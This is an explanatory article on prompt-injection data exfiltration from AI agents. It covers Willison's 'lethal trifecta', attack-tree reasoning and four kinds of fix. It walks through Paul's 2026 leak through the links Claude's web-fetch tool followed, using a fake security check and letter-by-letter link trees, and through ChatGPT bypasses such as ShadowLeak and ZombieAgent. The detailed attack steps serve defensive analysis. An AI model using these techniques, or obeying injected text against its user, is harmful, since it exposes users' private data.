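# Is closing one data-exfiltration route enough when an AI agent keeps the same capabilities?

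## Prompt injection, the three capabilities, and four kinds of fix

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A common aim is exfiltration, moving private data to someone who has no right to it. Vendors of AI assistants have dealt with many such leaks since 2023, usually by closing the particular path the data took, as Anthropic did in July 2026 with a web-reading tool in its assistant Claude. Whether that is enough depends on what the assistant can still do afterwards.

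### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the program carries it out, and the result comes back as more text. Each function the program offers the model is a tool, such as one that searches a mailbox or opens a web page. The model works from its context window, a single stretch of text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) writes this as y = F(q, C), where q is the user's request, C is the outside content and y is the agent's tool call. The paper treats the user as trustworthy and the suppliers of outside content as untrustworthy, but the tool call depends on input from both.

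Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by marking in advance which part of a query is data, so the database never executes it. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models allow no such fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

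Developers use special markers in the context window to show where the user's words begin and where a tool's output begins, and training is meant to teach the model to follow instructions only from the user's part. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these markers affect the model's internal states. They trained small classifiers on the internal states of four models to detect which source each model attributed a passage to. When they put text in a user's style inside the markers for tool output, the classifiers still gave it a 76 to 88 percent probability of being the user's. They then hid a command to send out a secret file in web pages that an agent was summarising, and varied only the wording around the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2 percent of the time where the command registered least as user text and 70 percent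 where it registered most. The four models are mid-sized and well behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages may not carry over. The mechanism still explains why a model that has resisted a command may obey it when the surrounding wording changes.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the internal representation of every data token by 90 degrees, which marks it as data for the model from the first layer onward. Attack success rates fell on standard tests, but the work covers only single exchanges, not the long chains of tool calls that agents make. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Six months later, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security organisation OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026,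 *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### One leak, step by step

Suppose Maya asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a parcel company. The message has a few ordinary lines about a delivery, followed by a paragraph in white text on a white background. Maya cannot see this paragraph, but the assistant receives it like any other text. It contains instructions to search the mailbox for the date of Maya's next hospital appointment and to end the summary with an image whose URL is on the attacker's server and ends with that date.

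The assistant runs the search and writes the summary, with the picture's address at the bottom. To display the picture, Maya's browser requests the full address from the attacker's server, which records the request, including the date. The server doesn't have to send a picture back. Maya hasn't clicked anything, and she may notice only an empty frame.

Microsoft (2025) puts image addresses first in its list of exfiltration techniques that researchers have demonstrated. This technique is easy to overlook because the browser sends the data, so data could leak even if the developer gave the assistant no tool for sending anything.

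### Willison's three capabilities

Maya's assistant could read private data, it read text that an attacker had written, and it could communicate externally. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can easily steal data through any agent that combines these three capabilities, in his 16 June essay *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He had already used the phrase "lethal trifecta" on 26 May, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, about a connector (a link that lets an assistant work in another service) for the code-sharing site GitHub. Researchers had posted a public message there that led an agent to look through its user's private projects and describe them in a public proposal. Willison wrote at the time that he did not know what the best fix would be.

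His June essay lists fourteen products where he had seen the same kind of leak, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025. He wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of these leaks, usually by locking down the route the attack had used. He did not think this would protect people who combine tools from different suppliers, because the ways a tool can pass data out are "almost limitless".

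Willison later made two stronger claims. In August, Willison (2025) said in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that removing any one of the three capabilities is enough to prevent the attack. This is close to a matter of logic, because with no private data there is nothing to steal, with no untrusted text there is no injection, and with no way out the data stays where it is. Removing a capability completely is difficult in practice, and he warned that ways out can take all sorts of sneaky forms. In September, Willison (2025) wrote in *How to stop AI's “lethal trifecta”* that removal is the only reliable way to prevent such theft. The second claim is harder to defend, and his August talk had allowed for a possible exception in CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that restricts what an agent may do with data.

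His word "easily" also needs qualifying. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, plain injected commands extracted a secret file in 0 to 2 percent of attempts with most of the tested models. Adding forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the rate to 56 to 70 percent. An attack may therefore take some skill, although the researchers generated their attacks automatically.

### The question in logical form

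The security specialist Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, proposed a way of drawing attacks that fits this problem well. The attacker's goal stands at the top, with the conditions for reaching it below. Some are joined by AND, so that the attacker needs all of them, and others by OR, so that any one will do. A leak of the kind Willison describes then has this form:

leak = private data AND untrusted content AND (route 1 OR route 2 OR … OR route n)

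A route is one way for data to leave. Closing route 1 makes the leak impossible only if every other route in the bracket is also closed.

Suppose Maya's assistant has four routes for leaking data, one for each technique on Microsoft's list. It can show images, show links that leak data if she clicks on them, use a tool that writes to a public code repository, and accept or decline calendar invitations. The calendar replies give the attacker a covert channel, a way to pass information through a feature not designed to carry it. Each reply to an invitation from the attacker conveys one yes or no, so nine replies can distinguish 512 possibilities, more than enough to identify any day of the year.

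Schneier also attached costs to such trees. Where the attacker has alternatives, the cost of the attack is the cost of the cheapest one. With invented figures for the hours of work that each route demands, the vendor's repairs have these effects:

| Routes closed | Cheapest route still open | Attacker's work |
|---|---|---|
| None | Image address | 3 hours |
| Image address | Public repository | 6 hours |
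| Image address, public repository | Clickable link | 9 hours |
| Image address, public repository, clickable link | Covert channel | 60 hours |
| All four | None | No leak by these routes |

The first repair adds three hours to the attacker's work. Schneier made a similar point about email encryption. He compared doubling the length of a key to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when installing a keyboard sniffer is far easier than breaking the key. The table also understates the defender's difficulty, because it assumes someone has listed every route. In a real product, the number of routes, n, is unknown and can grow with each new tool or connector.

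### Four kinds of fix

The formula leaves out the condition that the model must follow the injected instructions. With that condition included, a vendor can intervene in four places.

A route fix closes one route and leaves the three capabilities in place. When the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through image addresses to Microsoft, the company blocked that technique, and it says it also looked for variants and blocked certain untrusted links. In May 2025 GitLab, another code-sharing service, repaired a similar leak in its chatbot by limiting links and images to trusted domains. Route fixes vary in breadth, and blocking all outside images is a much broader fix than blocking one spelling of an image address.

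Capability removal takes away one of the three capabilities for a session, a user or a product. Meta's Agents Rule of Two and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode are attempts at this. Removing outside communication closes every exfiltration route at once, including undiscovered ones. But removing any of the three capabilities makes an agent less useful. An email assistant loses much of its purpose if it cannot read incoming mail, cannot search old mail or cannot send replies.

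With information-flow control, the agent keeps all three capabilities, and the program around it tracks where each piece of data came from. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes the rule as marking sensitive data when it is read, then blocking any tool call that would carry marked data to an unauthorised destination. Maya's appointment date would be marked, and the program would refuse to put it into an address on a stranger's server, whether or not it recognised the email as an attack. Someone has to decide which destinations are legitimate, and the mark has to survive when the model rewords or encodes what it has read.

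Injection resistance covers training, classifiers and reviews meant to stop the model from acting on injected instructions. Microsoft, for example, marks outside text by placing a special character between its words, and runs a classifier on incoming content to catch known forms of attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most attacks the company knows of fail because training leads ChatGPT to refuse. Microsoft calls such defences probabilistic because they make an attack less likely to work, whereas a deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail. A block on outside images and a correctly enforced rule about marked data are both deterministic.

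Vendors can add a user approval step to any of these. For instance, Microsoft's assistant in Outlook drafts an email, but the user has to send it. The protection then depends on how carefully the user checks what they approve.

### What "sufficient" can mean

Willison uses the strictest standard, under which a fix is sufficient only if no leak is possible. A fix for one route can meet that standard for that route without showing that the agent as a whole meets it.

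On a looser reading of the question, a fix is enough if it makes leaks rare enough to accept. OpenAI appears to hold this view. According to The Decoder, the company finds deterministic guarantees "challenging" and hopes to reduce real-world risk by repeatedly detecting attacks and responding quickly. In September 2025, The Economist similarly compared AI systems to Victorian bridges, whose engineers built in spare strength because they could not trust their iron. Willison replied that an attacker, unlike iron, will look for the one case in a hundred that fails. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 63 percent. This supports Willison up to a point, but attempts also leave traces, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack. He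 suggests that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

A third reading compares what an attack costs with what the attacker gains. In Schneier's example, the owner of a safe with $100,000 worth of contents can ignore any attack that costs more than that. By this measure, a vendor that had left only the calendar channel open might have done enough to protect a hospital date, but not the password to a company's bank account. The answer also depends on the attacker's budget, which differs between a criminal group and a bored student.

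### Harm without a leak

Willison notes that all of this concerns data theft, and that exposure to malicious instructions may be enough to cause trouble if a model's tools can do damage without leaking anything. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists deleting files, merging code, changing access policies and making payments among actions that are difficult to undo. An injected agent could also send phishing links to its user's colleagues, who would see a message from someone they trust.

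Closing every route in the formula would prevent few of these harms. In an example from David C, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it for interview. The candidate gets the interview without any private data being leaked.

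## Claude's memory and web-fetch tool: the route closed in July 2026

In July 2026 the developer Ayush Paul showed that a web page could make Claude send out his name, employer and home town while the conversation on his screen looked ordinary. The attack, described in *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026), worked on the standard claude.ai chat assistant without experimental settings, code execution or added connectors. It did not break the rule that Claude's web-reading tool already had against this kind of leak. Anthropic closed the route Paul had used.

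### What Claude remembered

An assistant's memory is the information it keeps about its user and brings into later conversations. According to Paul, Claude's memory had two parts. Once a day, the system condensed the user's recent conversations into a few paragraphs, which Claude received in every conversation. Claude could also search the full history with a tool called conversation_search when it needed more.

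The daily summary was less than a year old. In September 2025, Willison's *Claude Memory* described research by Shlok Khemani, who found that Claude started each conversation with no information from earlier ones and searched past chats only when the user asked. Once Anthropic added the summary, private data was in the context window before Maya typed anything, so an attacker who wanted her name no longer had to get Claude to search for it.

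Paul thinks AI memory systems hold more information than most password managers. The comparison is loose, since a password manager holds the passwords to other accounts, but people do tell assistants about confidential work and relationship problems. He points out that an attacker could use this information to blackmail people, impersonate them or get past their security questions.

### Which addresses Claude could open

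Claude's two built-in web tools are web_search, which returns search results, and web_fetch, which opens a page. The fetch tool makes only GET requests, the kind a browser makes to read a page, so it cannot fill in a form or upload a file. But the site's owner can read the address in every GET request, as with the image in Maya's email summary.

Anthropic had anticipated the simplest version of this. Paul set up a website, which he calls evil.com, and asked Claude to open an address on it that ended in his name. The tool refused. By trial and error he worked out that web_fetch would open an address only if it met one of three conditions:

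- the user had put the address in a message;
- web_search had returned it;
- a page that web_fetch had already opened linked to it.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, as it stood in June 2026, described a similar rule to developers who used Claude in their own products. Claude was not allowed to "dynamically construct URLs". Anthropic warned that some "residual risk" remained wherever Claude handled untrusted input alongside sensitive data. It suggested that worried developers turn the tool off, limit the number of fetches, or use an allowlist, a list of the only destinations the tool may contact.

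The rule stops the standard attack, in which an injected command tells the model to add the user's recent answers to the end of an attacker's address and then open it (Willison, 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*). The resulting address has never appeared in the conversation, so the program refuses to open it, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. Microsoft calls this kind of defence deterministic.

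Willison (2025) had been more guarded when the tool came out in September 2025. He wondered about a stricter rule, under which the tool would accept only addresses from the user's own prompts, and regretted that Anthropic's version "isn't quite that smart". Ten months later, Paul's data left through addresses that Anthropic's rule allowed but the stricter rule would have blocked.

### From following links to spelling

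Anthropic had a good reason to include the third condition, which let Claude browse as people do, opening a manual's contents page and then the relevant chapter. However, attackers can choose which links appear on their own websites.

No site could link to every possible fact about a person, so Paul made a home page with 26 links, one for each letter of the alphabet. He asked Claude to follow the link for the first letter of his name, and his server recorded a request for /a. He then made the server generate further pages on demand, so that /a linked to /aa, /ab and so on, and added a hyphen to separate words. When he asked Claude to spell out his whole name, the server logged ten requests, from /a to /ayush-paul, each one character longer than the last.

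So far Paul had given the instructions himself, as the user. In a real attack they would have to come from the page, and Claude followed those less readily. He did not expect a page of bare commands to work, simple injections gave unreliable results, and an invented loyalty scheme failed. He succeeded by disguising the site as a coffee shop behind a security check that imitated those of Cloudflare, a company that screens visitors for many websites. The check told AI assistants that they could enter once they had identified the person they were working for, and it gave a technical-sounding reason for doing this letter by letter.

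This fits what Ye and colleagues found about wording. Paul wanted the same information from Claude throughout, but he changed the story around the request.

Willison notes that Paul's server showed the false security check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude-User, the label that web_fetch attaches to its requests. Anyone who opened the same address in a browser would have seen a coffee shop's website. An accurate label helps an attacker choose who sees the trap, but it also lets website owners recognise AI traffic and turn it away. Cloudflare had blocked Paul's first test by adding a robots.txt file, which lists where automated visitors may not go, to his site without his knowledge.

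### What leaked, and how Anthropic responded

Paul's server log recorded his full name, his employer (Beem) and his home town of Charlotte, North Carolina. Banks and other services often ask for a home town as a security question.

Claude had no record of Paul's home town. In *The Read-Only Lie*, an analysis on a personal blog, dyb reports that Paul had never stated it and that Claude inferred it from the name of a high-school hackathon. A filter that compared outgoing text with the stored memory could therefore have missed it. dyb advises users to read through their memory and delete whatever they would not want an attacker to reach. Because Claude can make such inferences, users following this advice would also have to consider what each remaining entry implies.

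Paul reported the flaw through HackerOne, a service that passes vulnerability reports to companies. Anthropic confirmed it but paid no bounty because, according to Willison, the company said it had already found the problem internally. Bounty programmes often decline to pay for flaws the company already knows about, but Anthropic's explanation implies that the route was still open after the company had found it. Earlier, in October 2025, Anthropic closed a report about a leak through its Files API as out of scope, then reversed that decision five days later, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025).

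Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude's chat assistant by removing the third condition. The assistant can still open an address that the user types or that a search returns, but it can no longer follow links on pages it has fetched.

### How much a choice of links can carry

Suppose each page offers k links and Claude follows n links in a row. The server could then record any of kⁿ different sequences, and the most information that one sequence can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of that number:

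capacity = log₂(kⁿ) = n × log₂(k)

With 26 letters and a hyphen, k is 27 and each choice carries up to log₂(27), or about 4.75 bits. Paul's ten-character name used about 48 bits of capacity. dyb puts the whole leak at roughly 30 characters, or about 143 bits. This is slightly high, since the three answers in Paul's log total 26 characters if Claude spelled them with hyphens, or about 124 bits. Either way, the leak is less than 20 bytes, which is tiny compared with ordinary data theft.

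The formula gives an upper limit. Once a server has received "charlott", the next letter is almost certain, so the request that supplies it gives the attacker very little information. Requests carry more information on average when the secret has no such pattern. The figures below show the fewest choices that could identify some short secrets on a site with 27 links per page.

| Secret | Possibilities | Bits | Fewest choices |
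|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A day of the year | 366 | 8.5 | 2 |
| A four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 13.3 | 3 |
| Any sixteen digits | 10¹⁶ | 53.2 | 12 |
| Any 30 letters and hyphens | 27³⁰ | 142.6 | 30 |

To reach these minimums, the model would have to translate each secret into an efficient code. Spelling the secret out one character at a time takes more steps, sixteen for a sixteen-digit number, but is easy for a language model.

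The formula can also be used to assess one of Anthropic's suggestions, a limit on the number of fetches. An example in the June documentation sets the limit at five. Five choices among 27 links can still distinguish about 14.3 million possibilities, enough to cover every five-letter name. Such a limit makes a leak smaller but doesn't prevent it, and developers have to set it themselves because the tool has no default. It is still a better control than limiting the number of links per page, because halving the fetches halves the capacity, while halving the links removes only one bit from each choice.

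Security researchers at Tencent's Zhuque Lab rebuilt the attack in August 2026 against their own test agent. Tencent's *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine* describes a site with 37 links per page, one for each letter and digit and one for a hyphen, so each choice carried about 5.2 bits. The researchers planted an API key, a kind of password for software, in the agent's memory and recovered it from the server's log. Requests arrived one or two seconds apart, so leaking 30 characters would take 30 to 60 seconds.

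Tencent's agent was a much easier target than Claude because its standing instructions required it to follow any instructions on the web pages it read and to complete any verification step a page requested. The experiment confirms that the channel works on other agents that can follow links, but it doesn't measure how often the story would deceive a model trained to resist injection. In one published run, the agent told its user that the coffee shop appeared to be a security verification system, which might have made an attentive person suspicious.

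### Why the address rule did not catch it

Anthropic's rule prevented a model from writing private data into a web address, but not from conveying the data by choosing one address from a set in which each address stands for a different piece of data.

The attacker had supplied all the addresses on Paul's site, and none of them contained anything private. The address /m reveals something only when Claude, asked for the first letter of its user's name, picks it over /n. Every request passed the check because each address appeared on a page that Claude had already opened. Claude revealed the private data through the order of its choices, which the program did not check.

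If Maya had been called Nora, the server's log would have begun with /n instead of /m, so the log leaks the first letter of the name. To rule out such a leak, the program would have to ensure that Claude made the same requests whatever the private data was. Checking where an address came from cannot ensure this, because an address may come from a harmless source even when Claude chose it because of the private data.

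dyb explains the flaw as a confusion about the term "read-only": in this account, Anthropic checked that the tool made only GET requests and overlooked the information that flows out through addresses. This is a little unfair. Anthropic had forbidden invented addresses, and that rule would be pointless unless the company knew that addresses could carry data out. Its mistake was narrower. It controlled who wrote an address and left open who selected it, and why.

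### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson described this difficulty in 1973 in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote and wants to be sure the program won't pass the data to anyone else. Preventing it from writing files or sending messages is not enough, because it could, for instance, vary how hard the computer works, and a second program on the same machine could measure the variation and read it as a signal. Lampson called such an unintended path a covert channel. He considered cutting the confined program off from all others but judged that impractical.

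Lampson worried about a program whose author might be dishonest. An assistant presents the same problem while it follows a stranger's instructions, even though Claude's author is not the adversary here.

dyb calls link-following a covert channel in Lampson's original sense. One could dispute the label, because an address is supposed to tell a server something, namely which page the visitor wants. Lampson put a service's ordinary outputs, such as its bill, in a separate category, and warned that these too could carry more than they should. Under either label, anyone who wants to confine Claude has to consider everything that an outsider can observe about its behaviour, including things that nobody designed as messages.

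### What an outsider can still observe

The candidates dyb lists include the timing and order of requests, the choice of tool, the number of calls and the wording of the visible reply. These are inferences from Lampson's idea, and dyb tested none of them on Claude. Some would be much more useful to an attacker than others.

Search queries are the most open of the remaining outlets because Claude composes them freely. An attacker could inject an instruction to put private data in a query, but the query goes to the search provider, so the attacker would also need a way to see what the provider receives.

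Choosing among search results is closer to what Paul exploited. Claude may still open any address that a search has returned, so if an attacker owned several of the results, the order in which Claude opened them could carry information. With ten such pages, each choice would carry at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, so Paul's 30 characters would need at least 43 choices instead of 30. Preparing the pages would be the greater obstacle. Paul's server could create a new page of links whenever Claude requested one, whereas this attacker would have to get all ten pages into a search index beforehand and have them appear for the same query.

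Links in the user's own messages may also come from an attacker. If Maya pastes a newsletter into the chat, its links would seem to satisfy the first condition because they are part of her message, even though a stranger wrote them. But the attacker would depend on her pasting the text, and could not add new links in response to what Claude had already chosen.

When Claude opens a page on an attacker's server, the attacker can still see when and how often it does so. If Claude could open the same page anywhere from one to eight times, the count alone could carry three bits. According to the developer documentation from June, however, web_fetch keeps copies of pages and reuses them. Anthropic added this caching for speed, but it may also reduce how much data can leak this way, because a visit served from a stored copy never reaches the attacker's server.

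Other tools are a more practical concern. A connector or a place to run code gives Claude more ways to affect things outsiders can see, and the Files API leak is a demonstrated example.

Based on such possibilities, dyb argues that vendors close channels one at a time while the number of possible channels grows combinatorially with the number of tools. As evidence, dyb gives a table of six disclosures about Anthropic's products between October 2025 and July 2026, and describes them as six different channels. Two involved the Files API, and the table mixes the chat assistant with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and its office agent, Cowork. The table shows that researchers kept finding ways to get data out of one company's products, but not how fast usable channels multiply, since many of the possible channels carry very little data or deliver it to the wrong person.

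### The rule since July

The rule has changed differently for developers who build Claude into their own products through its programming interface (API). On 10 November 2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the documentation, still listed the results of earlier fetches among the sources that web_fetch accepts by default. An agent built on the API can therefore follow links from a page it has just read, as Paul's attack required, unless its developer prevents this.

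Anthropic has made it easier to prevent data exfiltration through the web-fetch tool. A setting called url_sources, which the June documentation did not include, lets developers switch off permitted sources of URLs individually. Developers can reproduce the July fix by accepting URLs from search results but refusing links from fetched pages.

| Source of an address | Chat assistant before the fix | Chat assistant after the fix | API by default, November 2026 |
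|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Search results | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Links on a fetched page | Accepted | Refused | Accepted |
| Claude's own invention | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The last row has an exception on the API. Some developers give Claude a tool that runs code. If Claude writes an address into the code and the tool prints it, web_fetch will by default accept the address because it has appeared in a tool's results. Anthropic documents this case and shows developers how to exclude such a tool.

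According to the November documentation, the tool also refuses any address that seems to include a password or an API key, unless the credential appears in the developer's instructions or in the text of the user's message. This rule might have hindered Tencent's researchers, although an address that grows letter by letter would reveal much of a key before it seemed to include one. It would not have stopped Paul, because a name and a town do not look like credentials.

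Anthropic has not explained in the documentation why the API's default differs from the chat assistant's. One plausible reason is that many developers need agents that can work through sites with several pages, and that an agent on the API has no data about a person until its developer supplies it. The difference leaves the decision to developers, some of whom will never have heard of Paul's attack. In Managed Agents, a version with a ready-made set of tools from Anthropic, web_fetch is on by default and developers cannot use the tool's limit on the number of fetches.

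### The merits of the July fix

Anthropic's repair has three strengths for the chat assistant. It is deterministic, so it doesn't depend on Claude recognizing the next cover story as false. It is also broader than the attack that prompted it. If Anthropic had blocked only alphabetical directories, Paul could have replaced the letters with pictures of animals. Anthropic instead blocked all links from fetched pages, so an attacker can no longer supply the links Claude chooses from. The repair was probably also easy to build, since it only removes a permission.

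Closing the route limits what users can do. Claude can still search the web and open addresses people give it, but it cannot follow a link from a manual's contents page to a chapter unless a search returns the chapter or the user pastes its address.

The alternatives that dyb discusses do not look clearly better. One is a gateway that strips every outgoing request of anything the agent has selected, which would also prevent Claude from browsing sites with several pages. Another would allow link-following only on domains that the user has named in the conversation. This preserves more browsing and requires only one confirmation, but it fails if the user has named the attacker's domain, as someone asking about a coffee shop's website might. A third is a detector that flags a series of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. Paul's attack would have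 triggered it early, but an attacker who knew about the detector could choose addresses that do not grow, and dyb admits that ordinary numbered pages can cause false alarms.

The July fix left all three of Willison's capabilities in place. Claude still has its memory, reads pages written by strangers and sends requests to their servers. The fix also did not make the false security check less persuasive. Unless Anthropic has separately trained Claude to recognise that pretext, someone who finds another channel could reuse Paul's version instead of inventing a new one.

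Since July, Anthropic has extended Claude's memory and limited what goes into it. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, from 25 August 2026 the memory also covers Cowork when it runs in the cloud, so two products now share one store of information. Users can see everything Claude remembers in a list of topics and edit or delete any item. Topics such as health and beliefs stay out unless the user chooses to include them. This reduces what a future leak could expose, whatever route it takes, although Claude's guess about Charlotte suggests that leaving a subject out of memory will not always keep Claude from inferring it. Memory is on by default for individual subscribers and free users, but off by default for organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans.

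## ChatGPT's rules on which web addresses may be opened

Letter-by-letter leaks existed before Paul published his attack on Claude. In December 2023, Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to send the word "hi" to his server as two image requests, one per letter. He was testing a control he had noticed that morning, OpenAI's first attempt to limit which web addresses ChatGPT could use. OpenAI has tightened the control several times since, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed it.

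### The first check and its exceptions

Rehberger had told OpenAI about data leaks through image addresses in early April 2023, and he recalls little interest there in fixing them. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, which Microsoft addressed in May 2023 with a Content Security Policy, a web page's list of the sites from which a browser may load images, scripts and other content.

OpenAI chose a different design, which Rehberger described in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web app sent its address to an OpenAI service called url_safe, and it did not show the image if the service classified the address as unsafe. Outsiders could only guess at url_safe's rules, whereas anyone can inspect a Content Security Policy. Rehberger tried an address for each of the 26 letters and ten digits, and nine of the 36 passed.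 He could find no reason why a.png was classified as safe and d.png was not. The iPhone app did not yet have the check, so the original attack still worked there.

The service also trusted some entire domains. One was windows.net, where anyone can rent storage from Microsoft and read the log of requests to it. An attacker could therefore put a victim's recent chat history into a single address. Rehberger reported this in October 2024, and the route was still open when he published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* on Embrace The Red in 2025. Changes around August 2025 dealt with the attacks he had shown, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

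Another trusted domain was bing.com. When Bing lists a website in its results, the link goes first to a fixed address on bing.com, which forwards the visitor to the site. In *HackedGPT* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable describe using these links to extract a secret from ChatGPT. They could not add data to a link because Bing's forwarding addresses cannot be altered. Instead, they had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet, and ChatGPT spelled out the secret by displaying the matching links in order.

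The Bing links alone would have been no use to an attacker, because ChatGPT had a second model, SearchGPT, read web pages, and SearchGPT had no access to the user's memory or conversation. Tenable's researchers got around this separation by making SearchGPT end its summary with further instructions. These then appeared in ChatGPT's own side of the conversation, and ChatGPT followed them. Tenable reported seven flaws and techniques to OpenAI and worked with the company to fix some of them. Tenable's advisory (2025) listed the url_safe bypass as unresolved when it was published.

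### ShadowLeak

In these attacks the user's browser sent the data when it displayed an image. *ShadowLeak*, published on 18 September 2025 by Radware, another security company, described a leak that did not involve the browser. The attack worked when a user had connected ChatGPT to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web.

The attacker sent an email with instructions hidden in tiny or white text. When the user later asked ChatGPT to go through the inbox, the agent read the instructions, collected names and addresses from other messages, added them to the end of a web address on the attacker's server and opened it. The request came from OpenAI's computers, where the agent was running, so an employer could not have detected the leak by monitoring every connection from its own network, or stopped it by limiting that network to approved sites.

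The attack worked about half the time with a simple instruction and a plain address. The success rate rose considerably when the researchers made the email sound urgent and the address look like part of a staff-compliance system. OpenAI later published an email of this type from a 2025 attack, which had also worked in half of its tests. According to OpenAI, classifiers that screen incoming text don't usually catch such well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI concluded that the system around the model should limit the damage even when an attack deceives the model.

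OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only "exactly as provided". ChatGPT then refused to add anything to an address, even when told to.

### ZombieAgent

On 26 September 2025, eight days after Radware published ShadowLeak, Radware researcher Zvika Babo reported a way around the new rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the attack, in which a malicious email supplied all 37 addresses ChatGPT would need, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The email told ChatGPT to find some private information and open the addresses that spelled it. Sending "Zvika Doe" took nine requests, one for each character.

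The private data determined which of the attacker's addresses ChatGPT opened, as with Claude's web-fetch tool. ChatGPT appended nothing to the addresses, so a ban on appending letters would have made no difference. One news report, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, slightly misdescribes the flaw when it says that OpenAI had not restricted appending a single letter to an address.

Requests do not always arrive in the order an agent makes them, so Babo also prepared addresses that included a character's position. If the secret is the PIN 7741, ChatGPT opens the addresses for "7 in first place", "7 in second place", "4 in third place" and "1 in fourth place", and the attacker can reassemble the number regardless of the order in which the requests arrive. Each position needs 26 addresses for letters and 10 for digits, so a block of b characters needs 36 × b addresses, and a block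 of ten needs 360. Radware leaves spaces out of this count.

The longer list probably also solves a second problem, which Radware does not mention. Tenable had noticed that ChatGPT answered from a stored copy instead of reopening a page it had already visited. With only 37 addresses, the second 7 in the PIN might therefore never have reached the attacker's server. The longer list gives the two 7s different addresses because it includes each character's position.

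The route was slow but could still do serious harm. Radware used it to collect email addresses from a victim's inbox, and the attacker's server could then send the same malicious message to each address. In another version, instructions stored in ChatGPT's memory made the leak continue in later conversations.

On 29 September Babo sent an improved version of the attack that had worked every time in his tests. BugCrowd, a service like HackerOne, reproduced it the next day and forwarded it to OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. For most of the autumn, a small variation on ShadowLeak still worked even though the original was publicly known and fixed. After the December fix, ChatGPT could open a link from an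 email only if the address appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it.

### Matching addresses against a public index

OpenAI set out the reasoning behind this approach on 28 January 2026. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check with these steps:

1. A crawler, a program that moves from page to page across the public web, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
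2. When ChatGPT is about to load an article or image without being asked to by the user, the program around it looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it automatically.
4. If it is not, the program either tells ChatGPT to try another website or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the address, explains that it may contain information from the conversation, and lets the user decide whether to open it.

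By Rehberger's understanding, an address that the user types into the chat also counts as safe for the rest of that chat.

This would have protected Maya, whose assistant put the date of her hospital appointment at the end of an attacker's web address. The assistant composed that address during the conversation, so a crawler is very unlikely to have already found it on the public web.

OpenAI considered a simpler approach, a list of trusted websites, and rejected it for two reasons. First, many reputable sites have redirects, addresses that immediately forward the visitor to another site, so a program that checks only the first domain can approve a request that ends up on an attacker's server. Second, people visit far more than a handful of well-known sites, and a strict list would produce so many false alarms that users might learn to click through warnings without reading them. A third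 reason, suggested by Rehberger's experience with windows.net, is that a trusted company may rent out space on its domain to anyone.

Exact matching protects against redirects that carry added data, because an address containing Maya's appointment differs from the one in the index. It is less clearly effective against Tenable's Bing links, which are fixed and contain nothing private. OpenAI did not mention those links in its January post.

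The check is also stricter than the one Anthropic was using when Paul attacked Claude, because the attacker has to get every address into the crawler's index before the attack. Under this check, Paul's server could not have created pages on demand. His method also used a separate page for every possible beginning of a name, and with 27 characters, even three-letter names would require 27 + 27² + 27³ = 20,439 pages. Babo's method is much easier to adapt to the new check because it reuses the same 37 addresses.

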